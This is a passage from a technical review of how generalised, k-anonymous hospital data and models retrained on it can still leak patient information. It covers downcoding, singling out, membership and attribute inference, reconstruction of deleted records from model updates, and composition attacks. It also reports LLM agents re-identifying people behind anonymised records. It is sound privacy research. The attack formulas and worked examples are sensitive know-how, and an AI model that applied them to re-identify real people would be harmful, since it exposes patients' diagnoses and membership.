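An attacker can use several outside files that each contain only some of the useful columns. *From Principle to Practice* (2023), a paper on collecting less detailed data for machine learning, considers an attacker with two files that describe the same people by different columns. One might list ages and occupations, and the other postcodes and medicines. The generalised table has all four columns, so the attacker uses it to work out which entries in the two files belong to the same person.

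Language-model agents can now do much of the searching that Cohen did by hand. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether agents could name the people behind anonymised records using outside information. In a controlled test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task seemed harmless, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when the instructions asked for re-identification. Newer models have replaced both. These success rates do not apply to a generalised table, because the study's other material, such as AOL searches, chat logs and interview transcripts, contains far more personal detail than such a table.

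The 1/k bound still holds against an agent if the list of quasi-identifiers is complete. But agents make an incomplete list easier to exploit, so the hospital can no longer leave a column off the list on the assumption that nobody would bother to look it up.

### Working backwards from the coarsening

Cohen also devised attacks on tables in which every column is on the list. They exploit algorithms that coarsen no more than they have to. His simplest example has four people and two yes-or-no columns:

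| Old (original) | Rich (original) | Old (released) | Rich (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | \* |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | \* |
| No | No | No | No |

The released table is 2-anonymous, but an attacker can still infer that one of the old people is rich and the other is not. If both or neither were rich, their rows would already have matched and the algorithm would not have hidden anything. The attacker has therefore recovered the whole original table, except for the order of its rows. Cohen calls this downcoding.

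If this table also had an exact diagnosis column, the attacker would still not know which of the two diagnoses belonged to the rich person. Downcoding is more dangerous when the algorithm has also coarsened the diagnosis, because the attacker may then recover the diagnosis too.

Cohen proves that the same reasoning can work on a large scale. The proof considers a table with many numerical columns, in which people form clusters of about k. Most members of a cluster are close to its centre in every column, but about one in k is an outlier who is far from the centre in roughly half the columns. When a cluster has exactly k members and one of them is an outlier, the algorithm normally makes that cluster a group. It has to widen the range in each column where the outlier is far from the centre, but it keeps the other ranges narrow, so the pattern of wide and narrow ranges describes the outlier.

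For data of this kind and a suitable hierarchy, the attacker can almost always recover detail in at least three eighths of the columns for a fixed fraction of the records when the table is large. A second theorem shows that the attacker can recover every value in the table with high probability, but this requires a more contrived dataset and hierarchy.

The attacker must know the hierarchy and how the data are distributed. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025), which presents a different attack on k-anonymous tables, argues that success on specially constructed data does not show that downcoding would work in practice. Cohen had anticipated this objection, arguing that an attacker could often learn the distribution from a separate sample, and that even a contrived example shows that k-anonymity relies on an unstated assumption about the data. Such an example is enough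 to refute the claim that k-anonymity always protects people when every column is on the list, but it isn't evidence that anyone can downcode a real hospital table. Cohen did not try the attack on existing software, and he identified the EdX students by matching profiles, not by downcoding.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that the attack applies only to minimum generalisation, which practitioners very rarely use because it is so hard to compute. Ordinary software produces a coarser table and often suppresses records as well. They argue that neither suppression nor averaging can be reversed. If the ages 43, 45 and 58 are replaced by their average, 48.7, the original ages cannot be calculated from that number alone.

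They are right about current practice, and Cohen himself knew of no software that guarantees the property his attack needs. But the difficulty of computing a table with that property is a poor defence. Finding the table with the smallest possible loss is hard, but downcoding requires only a table in which nobody could make any value more precise without breaking k-anonymity or departing from the hierarchy, and Cohen notes that this is feasible to compute. A hospital could produce such a table by accident if it ran an ordinary algorithm and then, to regain accuracy, restored every detail that k allows, so it should avoid that last step.

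The theorems do not cover Mondrian because it does not need a hierarchy, but its ranges can also reveal exact values. In the earlier table of eight people, the range 41–58 shows that someone is 41 and someone else is 58, because the algorithm took both limits from the data. The hospital can prevent this by using fixed limits, such as 40–59.

### Singling out

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019; journal version 2020) defines a mathematical test for "singling out", a phrase from European data protection law. In this test, an attacker sees the released table and writes a description. The description isolates someone if it fits exactly one row of the original table.

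Some descriptions do this by luck. In a table of 365 randomly chosen people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them about 37 per cent of the time. In general, if a description fits a share w of the population and the table has n rows, the probability that it fits exactly one row is

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

A description isolates a row if it matches that row and no other in the table. The chance of this happening by luck is highest when the probability that a random person fits the description is 1/n, where n is the number of rows, and it is close to zero when the description is much rarer than that. Cohen and Nissim say an attacker singles someone out if the attacker uses such a rare description and isolates a row much more often than luck would allow.

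An attacker can start with the values shared by a group in a k-anonymous table, which describe k rows. The attacker then adds an unrelated condition that is true of about one person in k, such as "born in the first six days of a month" for k = 5. The probability that exactly one of the five meets this condition is 5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴, or 41 per cent. For larger k, it falls towards 37 per cent.

Whether the attack beats a blind guess depends on how specific the group's values are. Suppose the hospital has 50,000 patients in groups of five. If the groups' ranges leave no gaps between them, a typical group's values fit one person in 10,000. Adding the birthday condition reduces that to one in 50,000. A description that specific, chosen without seeing the table, would match exactly one patient 37 per cent of the time, so the attacker gains almost nothing from the table.

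Suppose the hospital publishes the narrowest possible ranges for ten numerical columns. If the columns are independent and the values evenly spread, the ranges for a group of five people cover on average (4/6)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent, of the space the group occupied before. A blind guess that specific would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, whereas the attacker succeeds 41 per cent of the time. Cohen and Nissim expect most algorithms to produce such specific descriptions, because the algorithms are designed to preserve detail.

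The theorem establishes that k-anonymity does not guarantee security against singling out. A separate proof shows that differential privacy does. But an attacker who singles someone out does not learn the person's name, cannot tell whether the description matches exactly one person, and learns nothing about the patient from the birthday condition. Cohen later called such attacks potentially "unsatisfying" and used downcoding to build a stronger version that isolates many people at once with near certainty, though it requires the same special data as downcoding.

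The theorem also does not show that a particular table is unsafe, because a method that fails the mathematical test may still produce a table that would not help anyone identify a patient. *Anonymization*, a review article, explains that work on differential privacy mostly treats privacy as a property of the method, whereas the law treats anonymity as a property of the data, often judged in context.

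### Making the 1/k bound the definition

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez would replace the requirement for matching rows with probabilistic k-anonymity, a definition from 2012. Suppose an attacker has the released table, knows the method that produced it, and holds any outside dataset with names. The table satisfies the definition if the probability of correctly linking any person in the outside dataset to their row is at most 1/k.

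Shuffling exact values within groups of k, as Senavirathne and Torra do, can limit an attacker's chance of identifying someone's row to 1/k. Someone looking for the 58-year-old in a shuffled group of four has only a one-in-four chance of picking her row. *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013) shows that this probability can be difficult to calculate for other methods, then proposes swapping as a simpler case. This difficulty is the main weakness of the reply to downcoding, because the hospital can't tell from the definition whether an attacker could reverse its method far enough to identify someone with a probability above 1/k.

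It does deal sensibly with a fault that Cohen found in the EdX data. The universities had deleted some rows after grouping students by courses taken. This left 245 students with a unique combination of courses, so the table was no longer 5-anonymous under the old definition. But an outsider who finds the only row with a student's courses cannot tell whether it is hers or belongs to someone who matched her before the deletions. If the deletions did not favour particular students, the chance that it is hers is still at most one in five, unless the outsider knows that her row survived.

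The new definition does not protect against shared or unusually likely diagnoses. The four cancer patients' rows satisfy it because nobody can tell which row belongs to which patient. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge this and recommend adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness, which have the drawbacks already described. They do not discuss Cohen and Nissim's test. A generalised table can limit the chance of finding a given patient's row to one in five and still let an attacker isolate someone 41 per cent of the time, because the two standards measure different risks.

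The definition allows for any outside dataset, so the table with exact months of admission would fail it even if that column is missing from the list of quasi-identifiers. To avoid guessing what outsiders know, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest treating every column as a quasi-identifier. They argue that this still distorts the data less than differential privacy, which alters every record, because k-anonymity only has to alter records in groups smaller than k. But in a table with many columns, nearly every record is in such a group, so the hospital would probably have to go back to guessing which columns outsiders know.

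## What the retrained model still reveals about its training records

Suppose nobody outside the hospital obtains the generalised table, and the software company has only the retrained model. Anything the company learns about a patient must then come from the model's predictions or parameters. Generalisation often reduces how much these reveal, but does not guarantee that they reveal little.

### Why generalisation can hide who was in the table

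A flexible model trained on the raw table can fit each patient separately. If five patients have five different ages, it can learn a different prediction for each and get all five exactly right. Membership inference exploits that kind of fit. After generalisation, the five have the same recorded age, so a model that uses only age must give them all the same score. The score that fits them best is usually the share of the group who returned to hospital.

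This limits how much one patient can affect the model. Suppose h of a group's k members returned, so the score is h/k. Without one of the patients who returned, and with the group otherwise the same, the score would be lower by

h/k − (h − 1)/(k − 1) = (k − h) / (k(k − 1))

The difference is greatest, at 1/k, when she is the only one who returned. The limit is the same for a patient who did not return. With k = 100, one person's presence can change a score by at most one percentage point. A neighbour who has never been a patient also gets the same score as the members if his age falls in their range, so an attacker can no longer identify members by the model's unusual confidence. This probably explains why the attack on Goldsteen and colleagues' loan model did little better than guessing after generalisation.

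The limit holds only if the model sees only coarsened columns and the groups stay the same whoever is in the table. Few real tables are coarse in every column. Suppose the hospital leaves ten yes-or-no columns exact, and all 1,024 combinations of them are equally common. In a group of five, the chance that none of the other four people shares a patient's combination is (1 − 1/1,024)⁴, or 99.6 per cent. A decision tree can then tell the five apart and fit each one's exact outcome, as it could before the coarsening. If the patient's outcome goes against the pattern, the tree may add a branch that would not exist without her.

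### One person can move the groups

The groups can depend on who is in the table, as an example with six people shows. Three people, aged 31, 32 and 34, have label 1, and three, aged 41, 43 and 45, have label 0. The hospital runs Mondrian with k = 3 and replaces each person's age with their group's median. It then trains a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the closest age in the table and outputs the share of people listed at that age who have label 1.

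| | With the 34-year-old | Without her |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 31, 32, 34 and 41, 43, 45 | 31, 32, 41, 43, 45 |
| Median ages | 32 and 43 | 41 |
| Labels | 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Score for age 33 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score for age 60 | 0 | 0.4 |

With all six people, the median cut leaves three on each side. Without the 34-year-old, the other five cannot form two groups of three, so they stay in one group. Both tables are 3-anonymous, but an attacker who knows the procedure and the other five people can find out with one query whether the 34-year-old was in the training data. The query can even be about someone unlike her, such as a 60-year-old.

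The example also proves that this procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε. Let X₁ be the table of six people, X₂ the table of five, and S the set of models that output 1 for age 33. The procedure κ involves no chance, so Pr[κ(X₁) ∈ S] = 1 and Pr[κ(X₂) ∈ S] = 0. The definition would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0

which is false however large ε is. A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side. Here δ would have to be 1, which would permit anything.

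No deterministic training procedure can avoid this problem unless it ignores the data. If it satisfied differential privacy for some finite ε, removing one person would never change the model, so the hospital could remove everyone, one at a time, and still have the same model.

Randomness in training does not necessarily prevent this leak. Suppose the hospital instead trains a random forest, in which each tree learns from rows drawn at random with replacement. Everyone in the table of five is 41, so no tree can split and every age gets the same score. With the table of six, a tree can split unless all six rows it draws come from the same group, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. If the forest gives different scores to a 33-year-old and a 60-year-old, the 34-year-old must therefore have been in the table.

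This example is deliberately extreme. Both groups have exactly k members, so removing one person leaves a group with fewer than k, and the cut that separated the groups is no longer allowed. In a table of 50,000 patients, an attacker would also seldom know all the other records. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show that a typical hospital model leaks this much.

Extreme values can expose someone even to an attacker who knows little. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, describe a town where only one resident is worth more than $10 million. If a group of 20 people has the range $900,000 to $35 million, that resident must be in the table and worth $35 million. A model trained on the midpoints of such ranges can reveal the same information. The midpoint here is $17.95 million. If the next group down had a midpoint of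 $500,000, a decision tree would separate the two groups at about $9.2 million. Without the rich resident, and with the lower limits unchanged, the split could be no higher than about $3 million.

### Fixed ranges and a random sample

Li, Qardaji and Su also worked out when k-anonymity gives a formal guarantee. The hospital must fix its ranges, such as ten-year age bands and existing postcode districts, before anyone looks at the data. It then applies them to every row and deletes any combination of values that occurs fewer than k times. Every column counts as a quasi-identifier, including the diagnosis and the outcome, so the finished table is a list of combinations with a count for each.

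No patient's record can now move a boundary, but the counts can still reveal that someone is in the data. If 30 patients share a combination of values, an attacker who knows 29 of them can tell from the count that there is one more. To prevent this, the data holder first draws a secret random sample, including each patient with probability β. The attacker then cannot tell whether a high count is due to one more patient or to chance in the sampling.

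Suppose n patients in the full table share a combination, including the one the attacker is interested in, and the sample contains j of them. The probability of this count if she is in the table, divided by its probability if she is not, is

n(1 − β) / (n − j)

This ratio stays within e^ε as long as j is no more than γn, where γ = 1 − (1 − β)/e^ε. With β = 0.2 and ε = 1, γ is about 0.71. A count then reveals too much only when the sample happens to include more than 71 per cent of the people with her combination, when it would be expected to include about 20 per cent.

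If a patient is the only one with her combination of attributes, the sample includes her one time in five, and her row would then prove that she was in the table. Deleting groups of fewer than k rows prevents this. With k = 20, the worst case is a combination shared by 28 people. The chance that the sample includes at least 20 of them, which is the δ in the guarantee, is about 6 in a billion. δ rises to 8 in a million if the hospital wants ε = 0.5, and to 2 in a thousand for ε = 0.25.

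A model trained on such a table has the same guarantee, because differential privacy still holds after any later processing that does not use the original records. But the table would contain little for a model to learn from. A fifth of 50,000 patients is 10,000, which can form at most 500 groups of 20, while nine yes-or-no columns make 512 combinations. A combination would need about 100 patients in the full table to have a roughly even chance of being kept. A larger sample also requires a larger k. If β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, k has to rise from 35 to 60 for similar protection.

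The hospital also couldn't use Mondrian or let the original model guide the cuts, because both methods choose the ranges from the data. Li, Qardaji and Su show that it could instead choose the ranges with a differentially private method and add that method's ε to the total. Even then, the hospital would have to draw a new sample for each release. Publishing a second statistic about the same sample can break the guarantee, even if that statistic is differentially private, because it may remove the uncertainty that the guarantee relies on.

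### Which patients are most exposed

Most retrained models have no such guarantee, and the risk varies greatly from patient to patient. Overfitting makes membership inference easier but is not necessary for it, as Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*. The risk depends on whether a record influences the model in a way that no other record would. They attacked neural networks that predicted income from the Adult census data without overfitting, and targeted 13 people with unusual records. The attack detected them in only 5 per cent of the models, and 74 per cent of its positive results were correct. For one person, querying her own record never revealed anything, but querying related records revealed her presence in 14 per cent of the models, with no false positives. The question about the 60-year-old worked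 in the same indirect way.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) examined which records remain exposed after training designed to prevent overfitting. Most were outliers within their class, such as a photograph of a cat behind a red net. The analysis used images, and the model was still 8 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, close to the 10-point gap that Jebreel and colleagues count as overfitting. Still, the result agrees with what Long and colleagues found in census records.

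Generalisation protects some outliers. The hospital gives a 97-year-old the same recorded age as the rest of her group, or deletes her row. But generalisation doesn't protect a patient of ordinary age and postcode who has an unexpected outcome, or a rare blood result in a column that wasn't generalised.

A larger training set reduces the risk, but much more slowly for the most exposed people. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers built by adapting a pre-trained network. The attacker's average advantage over guessing was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples per class, so four times as many examples roughly halved it. For the most exposed image, halving the advantage took about 13 times as many examples.

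They then estimated how many examples per class would reduce the attack's success to the limit set by differential privacy with ε = 1. At a false positive rate of 10%, the estimate is 160 for the average record and 7 million for the most exposed one. At a rate of 0.1%, it is 19,000 for the average record. If a fifth of the hospital's 50,000 patients returned, the smaller class has only 10,000 examples. These estimates may not apply to tabular data, but Tobaben and colleagues expect models trained from scratch to be more vulnerable than the ones they tested.

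The best evidence on patients comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, in which Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of several medical datasets, including emergency-department records. They tested attacks that try to detect whether a patient's data was used in training. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. Among the most exposed 1 per cent of the emergency records, those of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were 126 per cent more common than in the whole dataset, and those of Black patients were 31 per cent more common. Larger models also exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, an attacker could detect almost perfectly whether a patient's data was used for none of the patients with a small model, but for one in ten with a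 large one.

Some emergency patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The hospital would generalise age and sex, but it would probably leave complaints and vital signs exact because the model needs them.

The figures for individual patients are probably too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models trained on random halves of one dataset, as these were, are more alike than models trained on independent data. This makes the effect of a single record stand out more than it should. Knolle and colleagues score each patient's exposure from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). By Jälkö and colleagues' simplest correction, a score of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, and 0.99 to about 0.95, so those patients would still be highly exposed.

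*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself when the training data contain no names. On this view, the dangerous attacks are those that work when the attacker knows too little to identify the patient already. The emergency-department result partly answers this objection, because the attack required only basic clinical facts. The attacker also may not need the record that the hospital used. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later ones, even after the patient's health has changed. The paper mainly warns that this shift may lead to wrong diagnoses for people who contribute data.

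### Working out a missing value

In attribute inference, an attacker who lacks one value in a patient's record can try each possible value and check which version produces the output most typical of a training record. This cannot recover the exact value in a coarsened column, because values such as 43 and 45 were merged before training. It can still work for a diagnosis that the hospital left exact.

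The outcome can be easier to infer, because a group's score is an average of exact outcomes. Suppose an attacker knows that a group has five members and that one of the other four returned to hospital. If the model's score for the group is 0.4, two of the five returned, so the patient must be the second. In general, her outcome is

k × score − (number of the others who returned)

With a larger k, the attacker must know about more people, but the subtraction works for any k if the model gives exact scores. If everyone in the group returned, the attacker doesn't need to know about the others.

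The model may have learned only that people like the patient usually return, so a correct guess about her does not always come from her own record. Differential privacy limits how much her record can add to what an attacker learns. Changing her diagnosis amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the odds between two possible diagnoses can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can end up at most 88 per cent sure.

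Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez consider attribute disclosure the most serious kind. By that standard, generalisation gives weak protection when a model predicts a confidential outcome, because the hospital has to leave that outcome exact in the training records.

### Answering queries or handing over the file

A hospital could keep the model on its own computers and only answer queries, or it could sell the model file, which would give the buyer access to the parameters. Researchers differ on how much this access matters. Khalil and colleagues cite an earlier result that membership inference from a model's answers can work as well as any attack that uses its parameters. Knolle and colleagues call access to the parameters a larger threat, but did not study it because they thought it unrealistic in a careful deployment.

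For a model trained on generalised data, the main difference between offering predictions through a service and releasing the model file is how much the hospital can withhold. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 returned, giving the group a score of 0.4. Without the record of one person who returned, the score would be 39/99, or about 0.394. A service that answers only "likely" or "unlikely" to return would hide that change. A decision tree's file contains the exact position of every split, and often the number of training records behind each prediction.

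Hiding the scores offers only limited protection, though. The 34-year-old's absence moved the score for age 33 from 1 to 0.4, which would change a yes-or-no answer too. A persistent attacker could also find the $9.2 million split without the file by repeatedly narrowing the range of amounts around it. About 20 queries would locate a split anywhere between zero and $40 million to within $40. A service can at least limit queries or end a customer's access, which the hospital cannot do once it has sold the file. TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works, reports that the team recommends strict control of access.

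Some newer models also need the records to stay available. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL learn from millions of simulated tables, then take a labelled table as input with each new case they predict. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on recent versions of both, using a maternal health dataset. With only the models' predictions, the attacks could detect the most exposed record almost every time. The attacked models used exact records, so generalising the records first might reduce the leak. But a buyer of such a model would also need the generalised table, or a version of it without formal protection, as with a nearest-neighbour model.

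### When differentially private training is the better choice

Differentially private training caps how far one record can change the parameters at each step, then adds random noise to mask what remains. The privacy guarantee covers exact columns, outcomes and outliers, and it still holds if the buyer has the file. A hospital should prefer this method to generalisation when membership itself is confidential, as in an HIV programme, or when it cannot judge what outsiders know. Differentially private training also works better on very wide tables. On the Purchase100 shopping data, for instance, it produced a much more accurate model than Goldsteen and colleagues' guided method did.

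The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy. On the same shopping data, though with a better starting model, Khalil and colleagues measured a fall from 87.5 to 61.2 per cent at ε = 2.38, and training took three times as long. Standard measures against overfitting kept accuracy at 87.1 per cent. They also reduced the attack's score from 57.3 to 51.9, where 50 is no better than guessing, compared with 50.4 for differential privacy. On average, then, differential privacy gave little extra protection for a large loss of accuracy. But these averages may hide a few people who are still badly exposed, and measures against overfitting set no upper limit on their risk.

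The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee and the amount of training data. Alrawajfeh and colleagues, who compared private models on 33 tables with up to 100,000 rows, write that the loss is often large, especially when the guarantee is strong. They measure the guarantee's strength by μ, and call it strong below 0.15 and weak from 0.6 upwards. An attacker who starts with even odds can correctly tell whether a record was in the training data at most 53 per cent of the time at μ = 0.15, and at most 62 per cent at μ = 0.6. Tobaben and colleagues say that the effect on accuracy is often negligible with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pre-trained model.

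Private training takes little computing time on tables of this size. The private logistic regressions took about 400 hours on graphics processors for 1,980 final models, or 12 minutes each including tuning. Alrawajfeh and colleagues cut the 12 minutes to about 10 milliseconds with PrivTab, a foundation model that reads the sensitive table once, turns it into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that summary. PrivTab was more accurate than private logistic regression and a small private neural network when the privacy guarantee was moderate or strong, but its advantage shrank when the guarantee was weak.

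PrivTab works only for classification, and its guarantee assumes one row per person. Hospital data with a row for each admission breaks that assumption when a patient is admitted more than once. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with a per-record guarantee of ε = 1, some patients with several records were more exposed than the guarantee would allow for a single record.

The hospital may also have to change the type of model. The 2025 survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* explains that boosted trees such as XGBoost are hard to make private because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and every tree uses part of the privacy budget, ε. If a total ε of 1 is split evenly across 100 trees, each tree gets only 0.01.

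Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer a variant called individual differential privacy, which needs less noise because it doesn't add as much for people with common values as for outliers. But it protects less against membership inference, so it would be a poor choice for the HIV programme.

Generalising a table before training with differential privacy can weaken the privacy guarantee if the ranges are chosen from the data. In the six-person example, the generalised tables with and without the 34-year-old have no rows in common. Changing one into the other takes six removals and five additions, so the limit on what an attacker can learn about her weakens from e^ε to e^(11ε). To keep the full guarantee, the hospital has to fix its ranges in advance or choose them with a differentially private method as well.

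## What comparing the old and the new model reveals

The hospital's retrained model replaces an original that was trained on exact records. Some outsiders may have used both. For example, a company that queried the original last year and kept the answers can now query the retrained model about the same people and look for differences.

### Reading a change in the score

The attacker picks a person whose record they hold and compares her scores from the original and retrained models. If the original model fitted her exact record and the hospital has since coarsened or suppressed it, her score should change more than if she had never been in the table.

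The Mondrian example of eight people shows how this can work and how it can mislead. Suppose the original model is a decision tree that uses only age and classifies all eight correctly. It scores anyone aged between 31.5 and 33 or over 42 as 1, and everyone else as 0. After the median cut, the retrained model's score for each person is the share of their group who returned to hospital.

| Age | In the table? | Original score | Retrained score | Change |
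|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 34 | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 35 | No | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 39 | No | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |

The 32-year-old's score drops sharply because the original tree had a branch for her alone. The 39-year-old was never a patient, but her score changes just as much because the median cut put people her age in the older group. To tell the two cases apart, the attacker has to estimate how much a score would have changed without the person's record, usually by training imitation pairs of models on similar data, some with the record and some without. Scores also change by chance, since two neural networks trained on the same table rarely give identical answers.

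The experiments described below all added or removed records. None compared a model trained on exact records with one trained on generalised versions of them, so we can only infer that the attack would work on the hospital's two models. The inference is strongest for patients whose rows the hospital suppressed, because their records are in one training table but not the other.

Two models can also reveal something that neither reveals alone. Working out a patient's outcome from one group score requires knowing how many of the others returned. With scores from before and after her deletion, the attacker needs only the size of the group, n:

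outcome = n × old score − (n − 1) × new score

If the score is 40/100 with her record and 39/99 without it, the number of people who returned differs by 40 − 39 = 1, so she returned. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar subtraction to explain why updates leak information. Anyone who has the average of a table before and after records were added can calculate the average of the new records alone. If there are only a few new records, their average reveals much more about each person than the average of the whole table does.

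### From one label to a whole record

Early experiments tested models that were updated with new data. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) continued training an image classifier on one new picture. They ran the same 100 test pictures through the classifier before and after the update, and fed the differences in its outputs to a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated updates. The network correctly identified which of ten categories the new picture belonged to 96 per cent of the time. When the update contained 100 pictures, it identified their most common category only 29 per cent of the time, though still at nearly three times the rate for guessing.

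Comparing two language models can reveal actual text from the training data. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) trained one model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus 940 newsgroup messages. They searched for phrases starting with "Turkey" to which the second model assigned a much higher probability than the first. "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second, although it appeared only six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using the second model alone did not rank it in the top 10,000.

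Deletion is closer to what the hospital does when it suppresses a row. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, trained models on 5,000 records, removed one record and retrained from scratch. Their attack used imitation pairs to distinguish the removed person from people who had been in neither table. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the Adult census data, they compared it with ordinary membership inference on the original model:

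| Type of model | AUC with one model | AUC with both models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Random forest | 0.459 | 0.659 |
| Logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| Neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The decision tree was not overfitted, with 85.3 per cent accuracy on its training records and 83.4 per cent on new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that trees are the most exposed because removing one record can change their structure. The neural network had a good result, but it was only about 76 per cent accurate, no better than always predicting the lower income class, so it had learned little that could leak.

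The attack weakened when more records changed at once. For a logistic regression trained on Instagram check-ins, the AUC fell from 0.972 when one record was deleted to 0.842 when ten of the 5,000 were deleted together. Chen and colleagues deleted at most 5 per cent of the records, but generalisation can change nearly every row, so the other changes would probably hide the effect of coarsening an ordinary patient's record. A patient with a branch of her own, like the 32-year-old, might still stand out.

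With access to the models' parameters, an attacker can sometimes recover the whole deleted record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, did this with linear regression, one of the simplest models there is. Let β_old and β_new be the weights before and after the deletion, x the deleted person's inputs, and C the matrix of summed products of the input columns. Then

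C × (β_old − β_new) = a × x

where a is a single number. Suppose three patients with 1, 2 and 3 earlier visits later spent 1, 2 and 6 days in hospital. The best-fitting line is days = −2 + 2.5 × visits. Without the third patient, it is days = visits. Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives −2 for the intercept and 1.5 for the slope. The entries of C are the number of patients (3), the sum of their visits (6) and the sum of the squared visits (14):

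3 × (−2) + 6 × 1.5 = 3

6 × (−2) + 14 × 1.5 = 9

The intercept counts as an input that equals 1 for everyone, so dividing 9 by 3 gives the deleted patient's number of visits, 3. The new line predicts 3 days for her, which is too low by a, also 3, so she spent 6 days.

An outsider cannot calculate C without the table, but can estimate it from a public sample of similar people. Bertran and colleagues used such estimates to reconstruct deleted records almost perfectly from models that predicted income from US census surveys. Membership inference on one such model alone had done little better than guessing. Reconstruction was less exact for logistic regression and support vector machines, but still accurate for many records.

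This method would not undo the generalisation of a whole table, because the change in the weights would combine the effects of up to 50,000 altered rows and contain too few numbers to separate into that many records. The risk is greater if a patient later asks the hospital to erase her data and it retrains the model on the generalised table without her. If the groups stay the same, comparing the models from before and after her removal could reveal her coarsened age and her exact values in every input column that the hospital had not generalised.

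*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that were retrained after some invented patient notes were deleted from their training data. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and birth date could extract 14 per cent of the deleted texts word for word from the old model alone, none from the new model alone, and 21 per cent by comparing the two. In a separate test on news articles, adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been removed reduced the leak only slightly. Other changes to the training data therefore do not always hide a deletion, although a passage of text is far more distinctive than a row of age bands and diagnosis codes.

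### People who stay in the training data

Most of the hospital's patients are in both tables, with exact values in one and generalised values in the other. The closest research is on people whose records stay in the training data when other people's are deleted. For them, a small change in the model's output can indicate membership. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed 5 per cent of an image classifier's training pictures. The model's outputs for the remaining pictures hardly changed, because it still had them memorised, while its outputs for pictures that were never in its training data changed more.

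After a patient's record is generalised, her score may change a lot if the original model depended on her exact age, or stay steady if the columns left exact are enough for the retrained model to identify her record. To know which result to look for, an attacker would need imitation pairs that copied the hospital's generalisation.

Chen and colleagues found only a weak leak for people whose data remained, with AUCs below 0.6 after one deletion. But *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026) reports that deletion can make the retained records easier to detect. Its attack, tested on six datasets and five deletion methods, classifies records as deleted, retained or never used.

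Deleting one person's record can reveal another person's value. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five patients are aged 31, 36, 43, 45 and 58, and the hospital publishes the median, 43. The 58-year-old then has her record deleted. When the number of patients is even, the hospital publishes the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is 36, which is the age of a patient who did not request a deletion. This matters for generalisation because some methods replace a group's values with its median.

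Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problem can be much larger. They construct a task that a differentially private method can perform safely once. If the data holder repeats the task after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can have them deleted one at a time and reconstruct almost the whole table from the results. This is a reason to distrust perfect retraining as a privacy guarantee, but because the task is artificial, it is not evidence that a readmission model would leak its whole table.

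### Two anonymous tables that leave one diagnosis

Generalised tables have the same weakness, and here the experiments did use generalised data. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish a k-anonymous table. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has been to both. Her groups look like this:

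| Table | Her group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, k = 4 | ZIP 130\*\*, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second hospital, k = 6 | ZIP 130\*\*, under 35 | AIDS, tuberculosis, flu, tuberculosis, cancer, cancer |

Only AIDS is in both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each table on its own would have left at least three possibilities.

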